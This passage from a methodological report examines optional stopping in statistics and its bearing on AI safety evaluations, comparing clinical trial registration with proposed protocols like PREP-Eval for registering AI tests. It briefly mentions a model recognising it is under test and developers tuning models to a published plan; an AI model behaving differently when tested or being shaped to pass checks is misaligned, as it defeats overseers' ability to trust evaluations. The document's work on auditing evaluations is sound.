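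Researchers often underestimate the effect of sampling until the result is favourable. Mayo cites simulations published in 2011 by the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn. In these, a researcher who starts with ten observations in each group and tests again after every new one finds a difference that isn't there 22% of the time.

The critics accept repeated testing if the analysis accounts for it. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes one correction. McPherson showed that a researcher who plans ten tests can keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% by requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each test. Followers of the stopping rule principle think no correction is needed.

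### Mayo's answer to the argument from intentions

Mayo calls her approach error statistics because it judges an inference by the error probabilities of the method that produced it. She is mainly concerned with the case at hand, not with how often a method fails in the long run. In her view, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, which is a test it would probably have failed if it were false. The persistent experimenter's claim to have found an effect could not have failed, so passing is no evidence for it. A model with a 5% compliance rate would fail a fixed run of 59 attempts 95% of the time, but it would fail only 91% of the time if the evaluator continued to 124 attempts when necessary.

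*Who Is Allowed to Cheat* answers the argument that stopping rules are private intentions by describing their effect as "real alterations to the probative capacity of the test". An experimenter who keeps sampling until the result is significant can never finish without a significant result, unlike one who stops at 169 observations whatever happens.

Mayo's colleague I. J. Good, a Bayesian, liked to joke that a user of p-values can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table while ahead. Mayo eventually told him that she had never understood the moral. Error statisticians consider it cheating to test repeatedly and then report the p-value as if the sample size had been fixed. They require a p-value that accounts for all the tries, whereas a Bayesian may ignore the repetition. She asked Good why the lesson wasn't that Bayesians are allowed to cheat, and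 he replied that he had never thought of it that way.

The statistician Peter Armitage made this point to Savage in 1959. If someone deliberately stops sampling once the result is far enough from their hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." David Cox and David Hinkley later turned this objection into the principle that nobody should use a procedure if it would give misleading conclusions most of the time under some possible state of the world. Cox thought the persistent experimenter, who samples until the result is favourable, was enough to refute the likelihood principle.

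Defenders of the principle reply that error statistics requires too much knowledge about what might have happened. Berger and Wolpert argued that a p-value would have to change if a researcher admitted that she might have continued after a disappointing result, and that it would even have to account for her chances of winning a grant to pay for the extra data. Mayo (2025) rejects this in *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (questionable research practices). Mayo argues that if a researcher planned 100 observations, made them and got a p-value of 0.02, that figure is right, whatever she might have been tempted to do after a different result. The researcher's admission could be a reason to audit her more strictly in future, Mayo allows, but it doesn't weaken the result she obtained honestly.

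A commenter on the post objected that any p-value depends on what the researcher would have done if the data had been different. Mayo's definition of the true significance level avoids part of this problem. It is the chance of a significant result at any look up to the point where testing stopped. For a run that stopped after 59 attempts with no failures, that chance is 4.85% whether or not the evaluator would have continued after a failure.

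A run that ended at 93 attempts with one failure is a harder case, because its figure still depends on whether the evaluator had planned 93 attempts or would have stopped at 59 if none had failed. The failure came at attempt 30, so the evaluator never had to decide whether to stop at 59. Mayo can say that the procedure matters and not the intention behind it, but here the two procedures differ only in a step that was never reached.

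### Fletcher's version of the argument

Someone who judges evidence by the likelihood can accept all these calculations and still deny that error probabilities measure evidence. Fletcher therefore restated the argument in terms that Bayesians also use. He starts with any measure c of how strongly data confirm a hypothesis, and asks how often an experiment would produce strong confirmation of something false. An experiment's confirmational unreliability is

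**P(c > q, when τ is true)**

where q is a chosen degree of confirmation and τ is a rival to the hypothesis that c measures. It is the probability that the experiment will confirm the hypothesis to more than degree q although the rival is true. Its confirmational reliability is one minus this probability. A Bayesian can calculate both numbers as easily as anyone else.

Fletcher returns to the fruit flies and supposes that the proportion with white eyes is either 50% or 60%. A researcher stops as soon as her data favour 60%, or after seven flies if they never do. With so few flies, the data favour 60% whenever white-eyed flies outnumber red-eyed ones. If the true proportion is 50%, her data favour 60% at the first fly half the time. They first favour it at the third fly in 1/8 of cases (a red-eyed fly followed by two white-eyed ones), at the fifth in 1/16 and at the seventh in 5/128. The total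 chance that she stops with data favouring 60% is therefore 93/128.

| | Stops once the data favour 60%, or at seven flies | Always catches seven flies |
|---|---|---|
| Data favour 60% when the truth is 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Data favour 60% when the truth is 60% | 85% | 71% |

Suppose that researchers using each plan catch the same seven flies in the same order. Under the stopping rule principle, their evidence is equal, although the first plan favours a false hypothesis 73% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Fletcher considers two possible requirements. The stronger is that an experiment must be reasonably reliable before it can confirm anything. The weaker is that when two experiments yield matching data, a large enough difference in reliability must affect how strongly they confirm a hypothesis. Anyone who accepts the principle has to reject even the weaker requirement.

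Fletcher doesn't claim this will convert committed followers. He wants to show what they are accepting, and he thinks it is a lot to accept because many working scientists already treat reliability as part of evidence. Psychologists who worry about results that don't replicate, for example, are largely worried about procedures that produce false findings too often.

In his example, any confirmation counts, however slight. If the first fly has white eyes, the data are only 1.2 times as probable at 60% as at 50%, and a researcher who began undecided would become 54.5% sure of the higher figure. If she has to wait until the seventh fly, she ends up only 51.5% sure. She therefore misleads herself often, but only slightly. If she had required data 20 times as probable at 60% as at 50%, she would usually never have obtained them.

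### How far a Bayesian can go wrong

Armitage had asked Savage whether a persistent experimenter couldn't also mislead Bayesians. Savage answered with a case in which exactly two hypotheses are possible, both stated in advance. The evidence for the false hypothesis is measured by the probability it gives to the data, divided by the probability the true one gives. Averaged over all possible outcomes, this ratio can't exceed 1, because weighting each outcome's ratio by its true probability gives probabilities under the false hypothesis, which add up to at most 1. So whenever the experimenter chooses to stop, the ratio can't reach 20 more than one time in twenty, or its average would exceed 1.

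D. Kerridge extended the result in 1963 to k hypotheses that begin with equal probabilities. However the experimenter decides to stop, the chance that the true hypothesis ends with a posterior probability of p or less is at most

**(k − 1) × p / (1 − p)**

With two hypotheses and p = 0.05, the limit is 5.3%. The case of the persistent evaluator is a less tidy test. Suppose a model's compliance rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal prior probability, and the true rate is 5%.

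| Run passes at | Data more probable at 1% than at 5% by a factor of | Posterior probability of the true rate, 5% | Kerridge's limit on being misled this badly | Chance of a wrong pass by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59, no failures | 11.4 | 8% | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| 93, one failure | 8.9 | 10% | 11.2% | 7.5% |
| 124, two failures | 6.1 | 14% | 16.3% | 9.3% |

The limit holds in every row. The second column also shows that the likelihood reflects some of the effect of continuing, since the failures that prompted the extra attempts are part of the data. A Bayesian who read the log would regard a pass at 124 attempts as weaker evidence than a pass at 59, even without knowing why either run stopped.

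Mayo objects that Savage had changed the subject. Armitage's experimenter was looking for any difference from zero, not choosing between two values. Kerridge's limit weakens as the number of hypotheses grows. At p = 0.05, it is 53% with eleven hypotheses and 100% with twenty. This is partly because the starting probability of the true hypothesis falls as hypotheses are added. Twenty equally likely hypotheses each start at 5%, so a true one that ends at 5% is as probable as it was before sampling.

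Birnbaum devised an example in which the conclusion depends on that starting point. A single observation can be any whole number from 1 to 100. Under one hypothesis all the numbers are equally likely, and under each of a hundred others a different number is certain. Whatever number comes up, the hypothesis under which it was certain has 100 times the likelihood of the equal-chances hypothesis. If all 101 hypotheses start with the same probability and the numbers really are equally likely, a Bayesian ends up 99% sure of a false hypothesis. If the equal-chances hypothesis starts with a probability of one half and the others share the rest equally, its probability stays at one half. Someone who refuses to use priors and reports only likelihoods cannot offset the factor of 100 in this way.

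Kerridge's limit requires a countably additive prior, meaning that if someone splits the possibilities into an endless list, their probabilities must add up to the probability of the whole. A uniform prior over every number from minus infinity to infinity breaks this rule because it gives each stretch of unit length a probability of zero, and those zeros would have to add up to one. Statisticians often use such a prior when they want to assume as little as possible, and Armitage had it in mind. Under this prior, a Bayesian is 95% sure that the true average lies in a range that excludes zero exactly when z passes 1.96. So when the true average is zero, the persistent experimenter can always make a Bayesian 95% sure of a range that excludes it.

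*Who Is Allowed to Cheat* quotes Berger and Wolpert as conceding that an experimenter who samples until the result is favourable would lead a Bayesian to believe, honestly, that the average differs from zero. They maintained that this is misleading only from the standpoint of someone who counts errors over repeated experiments.

A countably additive prior isn't enough if it spreads the probability smoothly. An ordinary bell-shaped prior assigns no probability to the value being exactly zero, so the experimenter can keep sampling until the 95% range excludes zero. The protection returns if the prior assigns a substantial probability to exactly zero. If that probability is one half and the true value is zero, the chance that the posterior probability of zero ever falls to 5% is again at most 5.3%.

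An AI evaluator might well use a smooth prior, such as one that treats every compliance rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Suppose the evaluator passes a model on becoming 95% sure that its rate is below 5%. The model could pass after 58 clean attempts, 92 attempts with one failure or 123 with two, in each case one attempt earlier than with the evaluator who used p-values. A model with a rate of exactly 5% would have a 9.7% chance of passing by attempt 123, and adopting Bayesian methods has not reduced this risk.

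The Bayesian evaluator has a different guarantee. If the models that arrive for testing have rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, at least 95% of those that pass will have a rate below 5%, whatever the stopping rule. The error statistician asks instead what share of unsafe models pass. Both questions are sensible for a safety evaluation, but the Bayesian's guarantee depends on having the right prior. If most models sent for testing had rates just above 5%, many more of the passes would be mistakes, and the evaluator's stated 95% confidence would be wrong.

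Gelman (2014), in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, thinks stopping rules cause problems for Bayesians mainly when they combine Bayesian inference with a decision rule that isn't Bayesian. Passing every model at 95% is such a rule unless somebody has weighed the harm of a wrong pass against the burden of further testing. Weighing these would call for different thresholds for different dangers. That is reasonable, but a developer who chose the weights could choose ones that produce a convenient threshold.

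### Planning, suspicion and measures of confirmation

Another Bayesian reply accepts that reliability matters, but only when planning an experiment. Backe (1999), in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, defines reliability as how well a proposed procedure can be expected to tell hypotheses apart. He argues that Bayesians have as much reason as anyone to reject some forms of optional stopping when planning an experiment. Fletcher answers that this doesn't help someone who has to interpret an experiment that broke the rule. Auditors are usually in that position. But a regulator writing rules for next year's evaluations is still planning, and on Backe's view could ban open-ended testing without taking a side on what data already collected mean.

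Steele instead tries to explain why the persistent experimenter seems so objectionable, and considers three possible sources of confusion. People may be thinking about how to design an experiment when the question is what its data show. They may be imagining that they will see only a summary of the results. Or they may suspect the experimenter. According to Fletcher, Steele rejects the first two and prefers the third. When one person runs an experiment and another assesses it, the choice of an optional stopping rule may reveal something about the experimenter's motives or beliefs. She thinks people mistakenly extend their suspicion to cases where it has no basis.

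To remove the suspicion, Steele imagines an experimenter who assesses their own data. The experimenter must choose between two hypotheses, with a fixed penalty for choosing the wrong one and a small penalty for each observation. The best plan is to stop as soon as either hypothesis is sufficiently well confirmed. Steele finds nothing troubling about this plan, even though the results determine when sampling ends.

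Fletcher points out that this experimenter will stop for a result in either direction, whereas the troubling one stops early only for the result she wants. He also denies that the suspicion has to involve dishonesty; an honest enthusiast can follow a highly unreliable procedure. Mayo and M. Kruse asked in 2001 why a determination to find evidence against a hypothesis shouldn't be taken as a sign that the hypothesis is false.

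Berger and Wolpert offer a more direct argument from decision theory. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to choose between catching twelve flies and catching flies until she has three with red eyes. Given the same twelve flies in the same order, she would estimate the proportion with red eyes at 25% under the first plan and 18% under the second. If her penalty is the square of her error, reporting the midpoint, 21.6%, under either plan would give her a lower penalty on average, whatever the true proportion is. Letting the plan change her estimate therefore makes it less accurate on average.

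Fletcher traces the difficulty to the conditionality principle from Birnbaum's proof, which this argument also takes as a premise. Someone who cares about reliability can reject the principle, because tossing the coin and then following a plan is a different procedure from following that plan alone, and has a different reliability. But she must then accept that an experiment she could have performed but didn't affects what her actual flies show.

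Daniel Steel (not Katie Steele) pointed out in 2003 that whether Bayesians must ignore stopping rules depends on which measure of confirmation they choose. Any measure that depends only on a hypothesis's prior and posterior probabilities will satisfy the principle that stopping rules are irrelevant, provided the experiments consider the same hypotheses, but other measures may not. *Stopping Rule and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2024) compares six measures and finds that uninformative stopping rules never affect three of them, including the difference between posterior and prior, but sometimes affect the other three.

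One of those three is Carnap's measure, which takes the probability that the hypothesis and the data are both true and subtracts what it would be if the two were independent. If the proportion of white-eyed flies is equally likely to be a half or three-quarters, nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones confirm three-quarters by 0.051 under the twelve-fly plan and by 0.013 under the other. The p-value against one half is smaller under the other plan, so the evidence against one half counts as stronger there by the p-value, while Carnap's measure gives three-quarters less support. The difference in Carnap's measure disappears if the researcher describes her data by the exact order of the flies instead of the totals. A Bayesian can make stopping rules matter by choosing a measure like Carnap's, but this one doesn't capture the concern for reliability that critics wanted.

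In *Bayesian confirmation theory and the likelihood principle*, Steel (2007) separated two claims that writers often combine under the name "likelihood principle". He found a compelling Bayesian argument for one, but no equally compelling argument for or against the other.

### What an auditor needs on each view

An auditor who accepts Mayo's view has to find out when the evaluator looked at the results and what would have ended the run at each look. For the log with one failure in 93 attempts, the auditor needs to know whether the evaluator would have stopped at attempt 59 if there had been no failures. The outcomes can't settle this, so the auditor has to look for a plan, a setting in the evaluation code or a message written before the failure at attempt 30. Knowing that the evaluator is generally honest isn't enough, because an honest evaluator could have followed either rule.

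An auditor who accepts the stopping rule principle can report that the data are 8.9 times as probable at a 1% compliance rate as at 5%, without accounting for an uninformative stopping rule. The auditor still needs the complete data, including any runs the evaluator discarded, and must defend the choice of hypotheses and prior and check the model of the data. In a comment on *Who Is Allowed to Cheat*, Gelman noted that a stopping rule that leaves the likelihood unchanged can still affect checks of a statistical model and make its conclusions more sensitive to mistaken assumptions. The stopping point may therefore matter if the auditor wrongly treats repeated attempts at one prompt as independent. Some newer methods, such as e-processes, keep their error guarantees wherever the evaluator stops, but only if the evaluator chose them properly beforehand.

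Above all, the auditor has to know that the rule was uninformative. Edwards, Lindman and Savage said they could not think of a serious example of an informative rule. They illustrated one with a man who wanted to know how often lions drank at a pool and stopped counting when lions chased him away.

In AI testing, the reason a run ended could easily change how much its log shows. Suppose that some harmful actions by a model crash the testing software before it records the attempt, and that a log ends after 40 clean attempts. Taken at face value, the log is 5.2 times as probable if the model complies with 1% of harmful requests as if it complies with 5%. If the run ended because attempt 41 was a failure that crashed the software, the factor drops to 1.04, and the log is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

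## Registered plans in medicine and in AI evaluation

Pre-registration can spare an auditor having to infer the stopping rule from the log. Medicine has used it longest and has good evidence of what outsiders find when they compare registered plans with published reports. AI researchers have begun to adapt the practice, but so far they have mostly produced proposals.

### What a trial registry records

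In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare how the groups fare. Before the trial starts, they describe it in a public database called a clinical trial registry. They list the sponsor, the treatments, which patients can take part, the planned number of patients and the outcomes, which are the things the trial measures, such as deaths within a year. They must also say which outcome is primary, meaning the one they will use to judge whether the treatment worked.

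Trial registries exist because of selective reporting. A sponsor could run several trials and publish only the one that came out well. Researchers could also measure a dozen outcomes in a single trial and report only the two that improved. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. This policy let editors refuse good results from trials that nobody had known about, although they still couldn't force companies to publish bad ones. Several countries, including the United States, have since made registration a legal requirement.

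A registry entry can change, so its history matters as much as the current text. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, keeps earlier versions, so an outsider can look up what the entry contained on the day the trial began.

However, registry entries often omit the stopping rule. The World Health Organization's minimum list of items for an entry includes the planned sample size but not the rule for ending the trial early. To learn the rule, an outsider usually needs the trial's full protocol, which is much longer and may not be public.

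Hundreds of journals also endorse the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT), the best-known rules for the final report. According to the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, authors should say why a trial ended early, who made the decision and what part the funder played in it. The guidance separates trials that ended because of their results from those that reached a goal set without regard to the results, such as a sample size or a closing date. Under this guidance, readers should draw weaker conclusions when the data prompted the stop.

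### Monitoring committees and stopping boundaries

Many medical trials include interim analyses, in which researchers check the results before the planned end. If a treatment is clearly saving lives halfway through, patients in the other group are dying for lack of it. But each check also raises the risk of a false positive, as it did for the persistent experimenter.

Trials deal with this by keeping interim results from the people who run the study. A data monitoring committee, usually made up of outside doctors and statisticians, examines the results, compares them with a boundary the researchers set beforehand, and recommends stopping or continuing.

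A boundary is a list of p-values, one for each look, chosen so that the overall chance of a false positive stays at about 5%. Three common types divide that 5% differently. The figures below are for five equally spaced looks.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
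| 5 (planned end) | 0.016 | 0.041 | about 0.05 |

The Pocock boundary is equally strict at every look, like McPherson's correction for ten tests. The other two boundaries make it very hard to stop early, when there are few data and chance has the most influence, which allows the final test to use a threshold close to the usual significance threshold.

In the AI example, the same evaluator sets the threshold, watches the failures come in and decides whether to continue.

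### Reports that leave out the rule

For *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2005), Montori, Devereaux and colleagues searched the medical literature up to November 2004 and found 143 trials that had ended early because the treatment appeared to work. Twelve reviewers, working in pairs, recorded what each report disclosed about the decision to stop.

| Item | Reports without it, out of 143 |
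|---|---|
| Planned sample size | 28 |
| Interim analysis after which the trial stopped | 45 (the results section implies 40) |
| Statistical stopping rule | 48 |
| Results adjusted for the interim looks and the early stop | 129 |

Of the reports, 135 (94%) lacked at least one of these, and only eight had all four. In 28 of the 48 without a stopping rule, the trial used no statistical method to monitor the results. The other 20 didn't specify a method.

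Some trials had a stopping boundary but stopped for other reasons. In 90 trials, the results had crossed a boundary. In 46 others, the decision to stop was unrelated to any boundary or no boundary was in place. Two trials stopped after an interim analysis even though they had planned none. One trial stopped even though a monitoring committee had recommended continuing.

The search could find only trials whose authors disclosed that they had stopped early. If researchers planned for 400 patients, stopped at 250 and described 250 as their target, their trial would not appear in the sample. The 94% figure may therefore make medicine look better than it is, because it covers only researchers who disclosed at least that they had stopped early.

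*An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, a later audit published in 2015, reviewed 68 trials designed around interim analyses, whose reports might be expected to describe the stopping rule most carefully. Of these reports, 22 (32%) omitted the planned criteria for stopping and 24 (35%) omitted the boundaries. Most of the 46 trials that ended early did so because the treatment looked unlikely to succeed, so the omissions aren't confined to trials with favorable results.

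### How far stopped trials overstate a benefit

In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) measured how early stopping affects trial results. They matched 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that hadn't, covering 63 medical questions. The reviewers who judged whether two trials addressed the same question couldn't see either trial's results.

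The comparison used relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the matching completed trials. If the completed trials showed a treatment cutting deaths by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. If the completed trials showed no effect, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of 29%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

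Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself. Trials stop early when their early results are unusually good, and removing them leaves completed trials whose average effect is somewhat too low. When Bassler and colleagues compared the stopped trials with all trials, stopped ones included, the ratio was 0.85. The direction of the effect is the same, but readers who use the 0.71 figure as a correction would probably correct too much.

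A formal stopping rule did not prevent the overstatement. The overstatement differed between trials with and without a rule when the researchers looked at that factor alone, but the difference was no longer significant once they accounted for how many patients had experienced the outcome. The overstatement was large mainly in trials with fewer than 500 such events.

Stopping rules still matter despite this result. A boundary limits how often a useless treatment passes, but the estimate when a trial stops can be too favorable, because trials tend to stop when chance has made the treatment look good.

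The AI example has the same problem. Suppose a model complies with exactly 5% of harmful requests, and the evaluator can pass it after 59, 93 or 124 attempts. The observed compliance rates in passing runs would be 0%, 1.1% and 1.6%, all far below the true rate. Even under a registered plan to make 59 attempts and allow no failures, the observed rate would be 0% whenever the model passed. An auditor who confirms that the evaluator followed the registered rule has confirmed the test's error probability, but should still report an upper limit for the compliance rate, not just the observed rate.

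The researchers had also published their own plan. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009) set out the study's methods eight months before the results appeared, so readers could check the audit the same way the researchers had checked the trials.

### Outcomes that changed after registration

Registration helps only if somebody compares the registry entry with the published report. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT.

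In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked for a protocol dated before each trial began. If there was none, they used the last version of the registry entry from before the start. One researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched the report for them, a second checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it. This took between one and seven hours per trial.

Of the primary outcomes in the plans, 76% of 97 were reported correctly, compared with 55% of the secondary outcomes. The reports also contained 365 new outcomes that their authors didn't identify as new, more than five per trial. The team counted any declared change as correct reporting, whatever the reason. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction.

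The team wrote to the five journals about all 58. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received. Some editors didn't seem to understand that CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes if they disclose the change. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

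COMPare examined outcomes but not stopping rules, so its 87% is not a rate of undisclosed optional stopping. Its method would still carry over to AI evaluations. An auditor would need a dated plan with its earlier versions, a report and several hours to read them carefully. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so auditors often have to rely on a short registry entry instead of the full plan. The project also shows that misreporting can remain widespread despite a register and endorsed rules if the people who could enforce the rules don't.

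### PREP-Eval, stage by stage

The most detailed proposal for registering AI evaluations is *PREP-Eval* (2026), short for "Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations". Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe it as the first step-by-step protocol of its kind. It has six phases and is meant mainly for small and medium-sized teams, but also for frontier developers, outside evaluators and regulators.

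| Phase | What evaluators do | What an auditor could learn about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | Define the purpose, the target and the criteria for success; list budgets, deadlines and risks | How precise the result should be; what happens if time or money runs out |
| 2. Evaluation design | Choose the tests and specify the analysis | Which figures will decide the outcome, and how the evaluators will handle uncertainty |
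| 3. Project plan | Combine these into one plan and deposit it in a time-stamped repository (step 3.2) | What the evaluators had committed to by that date |
| 4. Data collection | Run pilots, then the full evaluation | What changed after the pilots; times, model versions, settings and error messages |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis, check and refine it | Which parts of the analysis changed, and why |
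| 6. Conclusions and review | Write the final report and file it with the plan (step 6.4) | Where the work departed from the plan, with explanations |

Evaluators can keep the registration private, or share it only with a trusted third party or review board. This is useful for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a developer could use a published plan to prepare a model for the test. But an auditor eventually needs to see the plan and have some assurance that the evaluator has not kept several private plans to choose from.

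The protocol is less specific about when to stop collecting data. Its checklists include making sure the dataset is large enough, setting standards such as an acceptable width for a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data), and verifying that the finished data follow the planned sampling strategy. They have no item for a stopping rule or for how often evaluators may look at results during collection.

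A target width isn't a full substitute, because when an evaluator continues until the interval is narrow enough, the stopping point still depends on the data. For a low failure rate, the usual interval is narrower when there are fewer failures, so the evaluator would tend to stop sooner after good results than after bad ones.

Two other provisions leave room for optional stopping. Evaluators can return to an earlier phase whenever they find a problem, with no limit on how often. They are also told to remove sensitive or irrelevant details from the registered plan, such as team members' names and "exact timelines". The timeline may be one of the most useful parts of the plan for establishing why a run ended, since it would show whether a deadline was set before the results were known.

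Evaluators could fill this gap with a few lines in the project plan. For the model that must comply with less than 5% of harmful requests, a sufficient entry might be:

- The run consists of 93 attempts, each at a different prompt drawn at random from a named set.
- The model passes if it complies no more than once.
- Nobody looks at the results before attempt 93, except through an automatic check for software errors.
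- If the software crashes, the evaluator repeats the attempt and keeps the record of the crash.
- If access to the model ends before attempt 93, the report says so and makes no claim to a pass.

This entry is a constructed example and isn't part of the protocol. With it, a reader would know that the evaluator had not planned to stop at 59, which the log with one failure in 93 attempts doesn't show.

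Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on an earlier study in which Stephen Casper and others searched for prompts that made the language model GPT-3 produce false statements. In the protocol's terms, the aim was to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to over 70%. Casper's team trained a second system to write such prompts and tested 100 of its prompts alongside 100 ordinary ones. People judged 74% of the replies to the generated prompts plainly false, compared with 30% for the ordinary prompts.

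Carro and colleagues point out that the original study reported no measure of uncertainty for these figures. With 100 prompts, 74% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 82%, so the data strongly support an increase but don't establish that the rate exceeds 70%. The original researchers also hadn't registered a plan publicly. The plan in the demonstration gives a sample size of 100 prompts, but Carro and colleagues wrote it years later from the finished paper. A plan reconstructed this way will always match the paper on details like sample size, so it can't show whether the original team chose that number beforehand, though nothing suggests that they didn't.

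### An error budget that abandoned audits also use up

Registering one plan doesn't help much if an evaluator can start several runs and report the best. Suppose a model's true compliance rate is 5%, and an evaluator carries out ten independent runs, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model. The chance that at least one run passes is about 40%, even if the evaluator registered every run and followed each plan exactly.

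*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Discovery Certification Protocol. It is meant to check claims of discovery by AI research agents (systems that plan and carry out experiments), not safety claims. But its stopping rules are stricter than PREP-Eval's and would also work for a safety evaluation.

The protocol requires researchers to register the task, the model, the budget, the statistical analysis and the stopping procedure before the agent begins. After the agent produces its result, auditors give fresh agents the same starting information but not the history of the first agent's experiments. If any fresh agent matches the result, the claim that the experiments were needed fails. The claim passes only if there are no matches in a number of attempts fixed in advance and the upper limit on the chance of a match is low enough.

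The arithmetic is the same as in the safety example, but Ning and colleagues wanted 99% confidence instead of 95%. That takes 90 attempts instead of 59, and they registered 96. In two audits based on real datasets, one about yacht hulls and one about radar signals, none of the 96 fresh agents matched the original result, which put the upper limit on the match rate at 4.7%. A rare match is still possible, since an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 38% chance of failing all 96.

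Auditors may stop at the first match. This stopping rule depends on the results, but it can end the audit early only with a refutation, so it can't increase the chance of a wrong pass. A safety evaluator who planned 59 attempts with no failures allowed could likewise stop at the first failure without affecting the 4.85% error probability, provided the run counts as a fail.

The protocol stands out for counting unfinished audits against the total risk of error that the researchers accept. They set this total beforehand and allocate part of it to each audit. Every confirmatory audit, meaning one intended to settle the claim rather than help develop the method, uses up its share once it starts, even if it refutes the claim or nobody completes it. A researcher who abandons an audit because it's going badly therefore can't reuse that share for another try.

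A total budget of 5%, split evenly across the ten safety runs, would give each run 0.5%. The chance of any wrong pass would then be at most 5%, however many of the ten the evaluator abandoned. But a model with no failures would need 104 attempts to pass instead of 59. An evaluator who expects to need only two runs could give each 2.5%, and a model with no failures would then need 72 attempts.

The rule depends on a complete list of the runs started, so every attempt has to stay in the protocol's ledger, including timeouts, invalid answers and equipment failures. Under this scheme, evaluators would have to label a run as debugging before seeing its results. Otherwise they could relabel a disappointing confirmatory run as debugging.

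Ning and colleagues ran all the reported audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, which would require an independent authority to approve the registration and countersign the outcome. In an official audit, that authority would also keep its own record of starts. Without that record, a researcher could leave an unsuccessful start out of the ledger, and the error budget would still appear intact.

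### Who is registering evaluations

Several groups have recommended pre-registration for AI evaluation. Carro and colleagues cite 2025 recommendations by Patricia Paskov and others that treat it as a gold standard. They also cite similar advice for chemical and biological tests, and note that the British AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it used pre-registration to speed up its work while maintaining quality. In their view, none of these sources explains in much detail how to pre-register an evaluation.

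There is less evidence of routine use. Five of the six worked examples in PREP-Eval apply the protocol to studies that already existed, and the sixth is hypothetical, so none shows a team registering a plan and then being held to it. Carro and colleagues also examined recent system cards, the documents in which large developers describe a new model and its test results. They found very little about why the developers had chosen the reported tests or whether they had run others that they didn't report.

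Other documentation schemes, such as Evaluation Cards and Eval Factsheets, give evaluators a standard form for describing what they did. That makes reports easier to compare, but a form completed after the results are in can't show what the evaluator had planned. Carro and colleagues worry that Eval Factsheets could make questionable practices look respectable after the fact.

AI evaluation also lacks the pressure that made registration normal in medicine. Researchers registered their trials because journals would otherwise refuse to publish them, and later because the law required it. A developer can publish its own system card without anyone's permission. PREP-Eval does not settle who would receive and manage the registrations. Procurement rules or a regulator could create pressure to register, as could auditors who give less weight to unregistered results.

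Brundage and colleagues call for a standard auditing process that still lets auditors choose their methods and change the scope as issues emerge. They also want auditors to define the criteria themselves, with protection against companies gaming them. This freedom suits investigation better than measurement. An auditor who finds an odd gap in one log should be able to ask for ten more logs, but if the auditor reruns the company's test to see whether the model still passes, the rerun needs a stopping rule as much as the original did.

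### Plans that have to change

The main objection to registration is that evaluators of a new model don't know enough to plan. They may find that the model refuses in one language and complies in another, that half the tasks are broken, or that it has recognised the test. Following the plan to the end would then waste scarce time with the model and could miss its most dangerous behaviour.

Carro and colleagues reply that a registered plan is "not carved in stone". Evaluators may change it and explore freely, as long as they explain the changes and make clear which decisions came first. COMPare applied the same standard to medicine when it accepted every declared change. In their radar audit, for example, Ning and colleagues amended the rule for timeouts, published the decision under both the original and amended rules, and reported that the final verdict was the same.

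The reply works well for exploration, since a dangerous behaviour is just as real if an evaluator finds it by leaving the plan. It works less well for a claim that a model is safe. Suppose an evaluator registers a plan for 59 attempts with no failures allowed, sees a failure at attempt 30 and files an amendment extending the run to 93. The amendment is honest and dated, but the chance of a wrong pass is still about 7.5%. The amendment lets an auditor calculate this figure, because the record shows that the evaluator would have stopped at 59 after a clean run.

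Evaluators can avoid the problem by putting the extension in the original plan and paying for it there, as trials do with their boundaries. One such plan would pass the model after 72 attempts with no failures. If there had been exactly one failure, the run would continue to attempt 98, and the model would pass if it didn't fail again. For a model with a true rate of 5%, the chances of a wrong pass are:

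- at attempt 72: 0.95⁷² = 2.49%
- at attempt 98: 72 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁷ = 2.49%

The total is just under 5%. A model that complies with only 1% of harmful requests would pass 76% of the time, compared with 55% under the fixed plan of 59 attempts. This plan allows the second chance that seemed fair for a good model, but it requires 13 more attempts when there are no failures. Methods based on e-processes allow still more freedom.

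This works for surprises that an evaluator can foresee in outline, such as an early failure. A broken task or a newly discovered weakness may call for a different test. It is then safest to report the first run as it stands, including why it ended, and register a second one. Under an error budget like that of Ning and colleagues, the abandoned run would count against the evaluator even if there was a good reason to end it. That may seem harsh, but an auditor often can't tell whether the evaluator had a good reason or just a convenient one.

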